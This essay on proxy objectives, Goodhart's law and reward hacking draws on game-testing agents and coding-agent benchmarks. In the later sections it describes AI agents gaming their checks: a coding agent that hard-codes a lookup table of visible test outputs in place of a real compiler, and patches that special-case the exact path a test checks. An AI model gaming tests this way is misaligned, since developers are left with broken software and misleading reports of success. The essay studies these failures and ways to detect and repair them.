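A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the real goal. It can fail through neglect, where part of the goal doesn't affect the proxy and the agent has no reason to pursue it, or through gaming, where the agent does well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. An agent that finishes quests properly but never runs the error-handling code is mainly a case of neglect. Several well-known results about proxies predict that optimising one hard will eventually make performance on the real goal worse than it was at the start. The failure in the game-testing experiments is milder, since coverage rises and then levels off.

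### The boat that never finished the race

The standard example of an agent gaming its reward also comes from a video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat race. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

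DeepMind (2020) classifies the targets as a shaping reward, a reward for progress toward a goal. Such a reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. A potential-based reward adds reward for moving to a better position and subtracts the same amount for moving back, so going in a circle gives no net reward, ignoring discounting.

Even a small reward in the wrong place can have this effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach its final goal only through an intermediate goal that is worth nothing in itself. Suppose the final goal is worth 1,000 points, and the designer mistakenly gives a twentieth of that, 50 points, for every step spent at the intermediate goal. An agent that goes on to the final goal gets 1,000 points once, then waits a long time for the next chance. If the whole cycle takes more than 20 steps, the agent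 earns more reward by staying at the intermediate goal.

Unlike the boat, the quest-finishing agent does what its designers intended by cooking the dish and delivering it. Each run is a good test of the main route, but all the runs together leave out other cases, such as delivering the dish without a plate. Trying this would reduce the agent's discounted reward only slightly, whereas the boat would have to give up its best source of points to finish the race.

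The difference affects the remedy. A tester can often fix neglect by rewarding the missing part, as Mu and colleagues did with their code bonus. Adding a reward for finishing the boat race would not change the agent's behavior if circling still earned more.

Gaming the score can be useful in a test. A studio would want to know that players can outscore everyone else by circling in a lagoon, and Fuchs and colleagues used hockey agents to look for that sort of exploit. The circling was a failure for OpenAI because the team wanted to measure how well its algorithms could race.

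### Goodhart's law

Both failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The usual wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

The regressional variant requires only noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will not be the best players. In game testing, suppose that agents' average bug counts per run have a standard deviation of three, and that luck adds variation to each run, also with a standard deviation of three. If both follow a normal distribution, an agent that finds eight more bugs than average in one run is probably only about four bugs better than average, though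 still a good choice.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, optimisation reaches situations where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Ordinary players with high scores have usually seen more of the game, so score seems a fair guide to how much of it they have exercised. A trained agent that repeats one perfect route plays very differently from these players, so its high score is not good evidence that it has exercised much of the game.

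The causal variant of Goodhart's law arises when someone raises the proxy without raising the factor that linked it to the goal. For example, long sessions give human testers both higher scores and higher coverage. Training an agent to score well in 45 steps raises the score without the long session that also raised coverage.

The adversarial variant involves someone with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which they treat as possibly legendary, of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Similarly, if a studio pays a contractor by code coverage, the contractor could run every line without checking any of the results.

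Manheim and Garrabrant describe the four variants as simple models, and one case can fit several. The quest agent fits the extremal and causal variants best. None of the four shows whether further optimisation is useless or harmful.

### Useless or harmful?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study that question with a one-line model:

M = G + ξ

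Here G is the true goal, M is the measure and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Optimising means keeping only the candidates with the highest M. The outcome depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values.

In one of their cases, selecting harder on M eventually stops raising G. For example, suppose G is the share of the code that a candidate agent covers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and M is G plus a discrepancy that is independent of G and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.25. Average coverage is 50% with no selection and about 77% among the quarter of candidates with the highest M. It is still about 77% if only the top one in a million by M is kept.

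The reason is that an exponential discrepancy has no memory. Once the threshold m is above 1, no candidate can pass it on coverage alone. The chance that a candidate with coverage g passes is then

P(ξ > m − g) = e^(−4(m − g)) = e^(−4m) × e^(4g)

Raising m shrinks every candidate's chance by the same factor, so the mix of high- and low-coverage agents among the survivors never changes.

The result changes with the distribution of the discrepancy ξ. If ξ and the goal G are both normally distributed, the correlation between the measure M and G weakens among the top candidates, but extremely slowly. If very large values of ξ are much more common than very large values of G, selecting harder on M can lower G, because an enormous M then probably comes from an enormous ξ, much as the boat's score came from the lagoon.

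Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and sort the outcomes into four:

| Outcome | What happens as selection on the measure gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure stops being informative, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
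| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

These models describe choosing among finished candidates and leave out how training produces them. They show that a ceiling and a collapse are both possible, and that the law's usual wording doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Parts of the goal that compete for test steps

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the neglect of attributes that a proxy objective omits. In the model, a person's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the agent optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

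Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were not, the agent could lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes.

That is not necessarily disastrous, but the second theorem gives conditions under which the person's utility must end up below any chosen level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Total utility rises, levels off, and then falls below where it started.

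In game testing, the limited resource is test steps and the attributes are branches. Suppose an agent has 100 steps and the code has two parts, the main route and the error handling. Let x and y be the steps that exercise each part. Further tests of the same code usually find less, so let the value of the test be √x + √y. The agent's reward is √x, and before training it wastes most of its steps wandering about:

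| | Main route (x) | Error handling (y) | Wasted | Reward | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 9 | 87 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| After it stops wasting steps | 91 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| At the highest reward | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Best division | 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

Training first increases the value, because the agent puts wasted steps to use. It then reduces the value a little, because the last gains in reward come from giving up error handling. The value still ends at twice what it was before training. The loss is limited because an agent cannot spend fewer than zero steps on error handling and an untested branch adds nothing to the value but does not reduce it, whereas community well-being has no such lower limit.

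This protection applies only to what the agent contributes. If a studio stops using human testers because the agent has a 98% success rate, its testing could become worse than it was before.

Competition for steps is also weaker than in the model. An agent that finishes a quest in 45 steps of a 300-step game still has time to burn an onion. Steps become scarce only over the whole test, in which the agent can use 100,000 steps repeating the same quest about 2,200 times.

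Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend changing the proxy as the agent works. At each stage, the designer should reward the attributes where a little more would help most for the resources it takes. They prove that this guarantees improvement as long as the agent wastes nothing and doesn't change things too much between updates. In the second row of the table, one more step is worth about 0.05 on the main route and 0.17 on error handling, so the tester should switch the reward to error handling. The hockey experiment followed a similar principle by withdrawing the reward for each exploit once an agent had found it.

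### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a strict standard. Let J₁(π) be the return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from π to π′ improves the proxy but makes things worse.

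One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic over cleaning both other rooms. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, because any choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is then at least as good overall. A reward can safely omit things if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. A reward that covers only a game's main route fails this condition when an update puts much of its code off that route.

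If the robot can act at random, even the safe case becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a set of policies includes all small variations in how often an agent takes each action, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from the trivial case of a reward that ranks them all equal. This remains true if the set is limited to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

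The definition covers both neglect and gaming, so it is poorly suited to telling them apart. It is also deliberately cautious, because it requires only that the two policies exist, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking, based on comparison with a "base policy", meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

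In one simulation, a few self-driving cars try to improve traffic. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times, so speed is a reasonable proxy for them. An agent that maximised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway flowing freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The penalty for commuting time grew to about 25 times its level under the base policy.

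Laidlaw and colleagues prevent this by penalising the agent for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. With the best version of the penalty, commuting time in the traffic simulation fell to about half its base level. But the same penalty would often be counterproductive for a game tester. Random play almost never reaches a second level or a late delivery, so penalising departures from it would discourage the agent from reaching untested code.

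### A ceiling in the game-testing results

The agents that Mu and colleagues rewarded for finishing quests were not hacking in this sense if random play is the base policy, because they covered far more of the changed code than random play did. Rewarding every quest step sharply raised the success rate but barely changed coverage, which resembles the weak form of Goodhart's law rather than the strong one.

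One reason for caution is that these are different agents with different rewards, compared after training. Nobody has published a curve showing how a single policy's coverage changes as it gets better at the quests. The reported percentages may also come from SMART's cumulative record of covered code, in which case they could not have fallen even if the finished policy exercised much less code than the early one. Bergdahl and colleagues did see their agents visit fewer places late in training than early on.

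The choice of base policy also matters. Random play is easy to beat, so an agent that covers more code than random play might still cover less than a human tester. In *Minecraft*, random play finished no quests, so the quest reward never varied and could not correlate with coverage. The quest reward was therefore not a proxy relative to random play under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

A rising total can also hide declines in some of its parts. In NetEase's tower-defence game, training made the agents better testers overall but worse at finding the two bugs that appear when a player destroys every tower.

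Agents trained with SMART's reward for new code alone achieved less coverage than random play because they failed to learn how to increase that reward. This was not an example of Goodhart's law, since the reward and the goal were almost the same quantity.

The formal definitions in Skalse et al. and Laidlaw et al. do not strictly apply to coverage, because they treat the true reward as a sum over steps, while coverage counts a branch only the first time any run reaches it.

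### Coding agents that learn from tests

When an AI agent writes software, tests serve as the reward. Developers keep the programs that pass, or train the agent on them, so an incomplete set of tests is an incomplete proxy for working software. In game testing the roles are reversed, and the agent tests code that someone else wrote.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the resulting gap in May 2026. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task had a written specification and a set of visible tests, which the agent could run as often as it liked. Each visible test checked one feature. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, and the specification stated that the program would have to handle combinations. The gap is

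Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was often large and grew with the size of the task. In the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

One agent that was supposed to write a C compiler instead gamed the visible tests with a 2,900-line lookup table of their correct outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but discarded it because its visible score was lower.

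Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and never made them work together. In one SQL database, the commands for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups each passed their own tests, but a query that used all three failed. That program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", although they accept that this kind of failure isn't deliberate. It is closer to neglect, and some of it may not even be that, since combinations are harder to get right and an honest programmer would get some of them wrong too.

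The obvious remedy is to add the missing tests. Zhao and colleagues tried this by including feature combinations in the visible set while keeping the hidden set unchanged. The results were mixed:

- On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9.
- On the C compiler, it widened by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on closely connected code.
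- On several other tasks, it hardly moved.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that more tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the signal. Similarly, in the SMART results, the code bonus worked for agents that had learned to play from the step rewards, but it failed on its own. The gap is an awkward measure for this comparison, though. If the visible score includes the added tests, a harder visible set can lower that score and so shrink the gap without improving the program.

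In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for the same weakness in tasks that developers use to train and evaluate coding agents. An AI attacker tried to write patches that passed a task's tests without fixing the bug. The first version of the audit, in June 2026, reported that it had succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Rajan later ran the patches alongside the reference fixes and found that, on three of those 14 tasks, the only passing patches were the correct fix. This lowered the rate to 22.4%.

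A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised it to 57.8%, but its prompt included the first 30 lines of the reference fix. Without those lines, the rate was 32.0%. A patch can also behave differently from the reference without being wrong. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions, the 57.8% falls to 21.8%.

Wrong fixes also got into training data. Rajan checked 873 successful runs from the data behind an open coding agent, and AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. One patch made an exception for the exact path that the test checked, which is gaming. In a second data set, two tasks had tests that checked only unrelated changes, so a patch could ignore the bug entirely and still get full reward, which is a clear case of neglect.

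Repairing the tests proved difficult. A language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of those with a clear result also rejected the correct fix. In the first repair run, an AI judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. By the November 2026 version of the audit, however, Rajan had working tests against 290 of 324 wrong fixes in that agent's training data. Rajan also cites a project that lowered the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 on another benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%. But SWE-bench Pro V2 still accepted wrong patches on 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled, even though its developers had spent 404 engineering hours on repairs.

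Knowing that a test would accept a wrong patch doesn't tell us how often agents submit one. Among 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. A separate 2026 audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark. The two used different models, runs and standards of proof, and Rajan's figure is a lower bound, so the true rate is very uncertain. The harm to training is also unclear. In one experiment that Rajan cites, leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points.

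A more capable agent appears to be better at finding loopholes but to need them less. The stronger attacker in Rajan's audit broke more tests, while the stronger models in *SpecBench* had smaller gaps. Much of this difference comes from the instructions, since Rajan asked for wrong patches and Zhao and colleagues asked for working programs.

### What testers can measure

Game testing is an unusually easy case of the proxy problem because testers can measure what the proxy leaves out. Instrumentation can list the branches that no run has reached, even when the agent's reward does not depend on the code. A tester can see from the list that no run has included a late delivery and write a test for it. The designers of a recommendation system have no such list of its failures to improve community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely hard to measure.

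Coding agents fall in between. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* and the reference fixes in Rajan's audit play a similar role to instrumentation, but somebody has to write them. Zhao and colleagues also warn that passing a finite set of hidden tests does not prove a program correct.

Coverage is also a less informative check once it becomes the reward. An agent trained to finish quests isn't rewarded for reducing the number of unexecuted branches, so testers can use a list of those branches to see what it missed. If an agent is rewarded for running new code, its training is meant to produce high coverage, and testers need other evidence that the runs were useful. Planted faults that play no part in the reward would be a better check, since coverage is an imperfect guide to bugs even when it isn't rewarded.

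Another reason a test agent's neglect is relatively harmless is that the agent plays a copy of the game, and ignoring the error-handling code does not damage it. The self-driving cars that ignored the on-ramps made journeys longer in a simulation, but a similar system on real roads would hurt people before anyone had finished measuring the problem.

### The case for several narrow rewards

A narrow reward may do no harm if something else covers what it leaves out. A studio needs its whole set of tests, rather than any single agent, to cover everything, and specialists may be easier to train than a generalist with a complicated reward. In the example with 100 steps, an agent rewarded only for the main route and another rewarded only for error handling, with 50 steps each, together reach the best possible total of 14.1.

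Some of the most successful game-testing methods already work this way. Neatest uses separate code targets, and the hockey agents each looked for one way to score. Even random play, a weak tester overall, complemented the trained agents in the NetEase games.

The argument depends on the specialists missing different parts of the code. Ten agents that each finish the quest in a different way may all leave the rejection code untested. Someone also has to notice what all the agents miss and create a reward for testing it, which is much easier with a list of unexecuted branches.

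Combining several measures into one has a similar condition. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that averaging several proxies for the same goal might weaken Goodhart's law, and leave the idea for future work. Suppose each measure equals the goal plus an independent error that varies as much as the goal does, with both normally distributed. When an agent stands out on one measure, about half of its apparent advantage is real. When it stands out on the average of four, about 80% is real, because the errors partly cancel.

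If all four measures share the same error, the figure stays at 50% no matter how many more the tester adds. Score, level reached and quest completion all measure success at the game, and none rises when an agent tries to deliver the wrong dish. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several metrics at once leads to similar dynamics. A fourth measure of success would therefore add little, while even a crude count of rejected actions would provide information that the first three lack.
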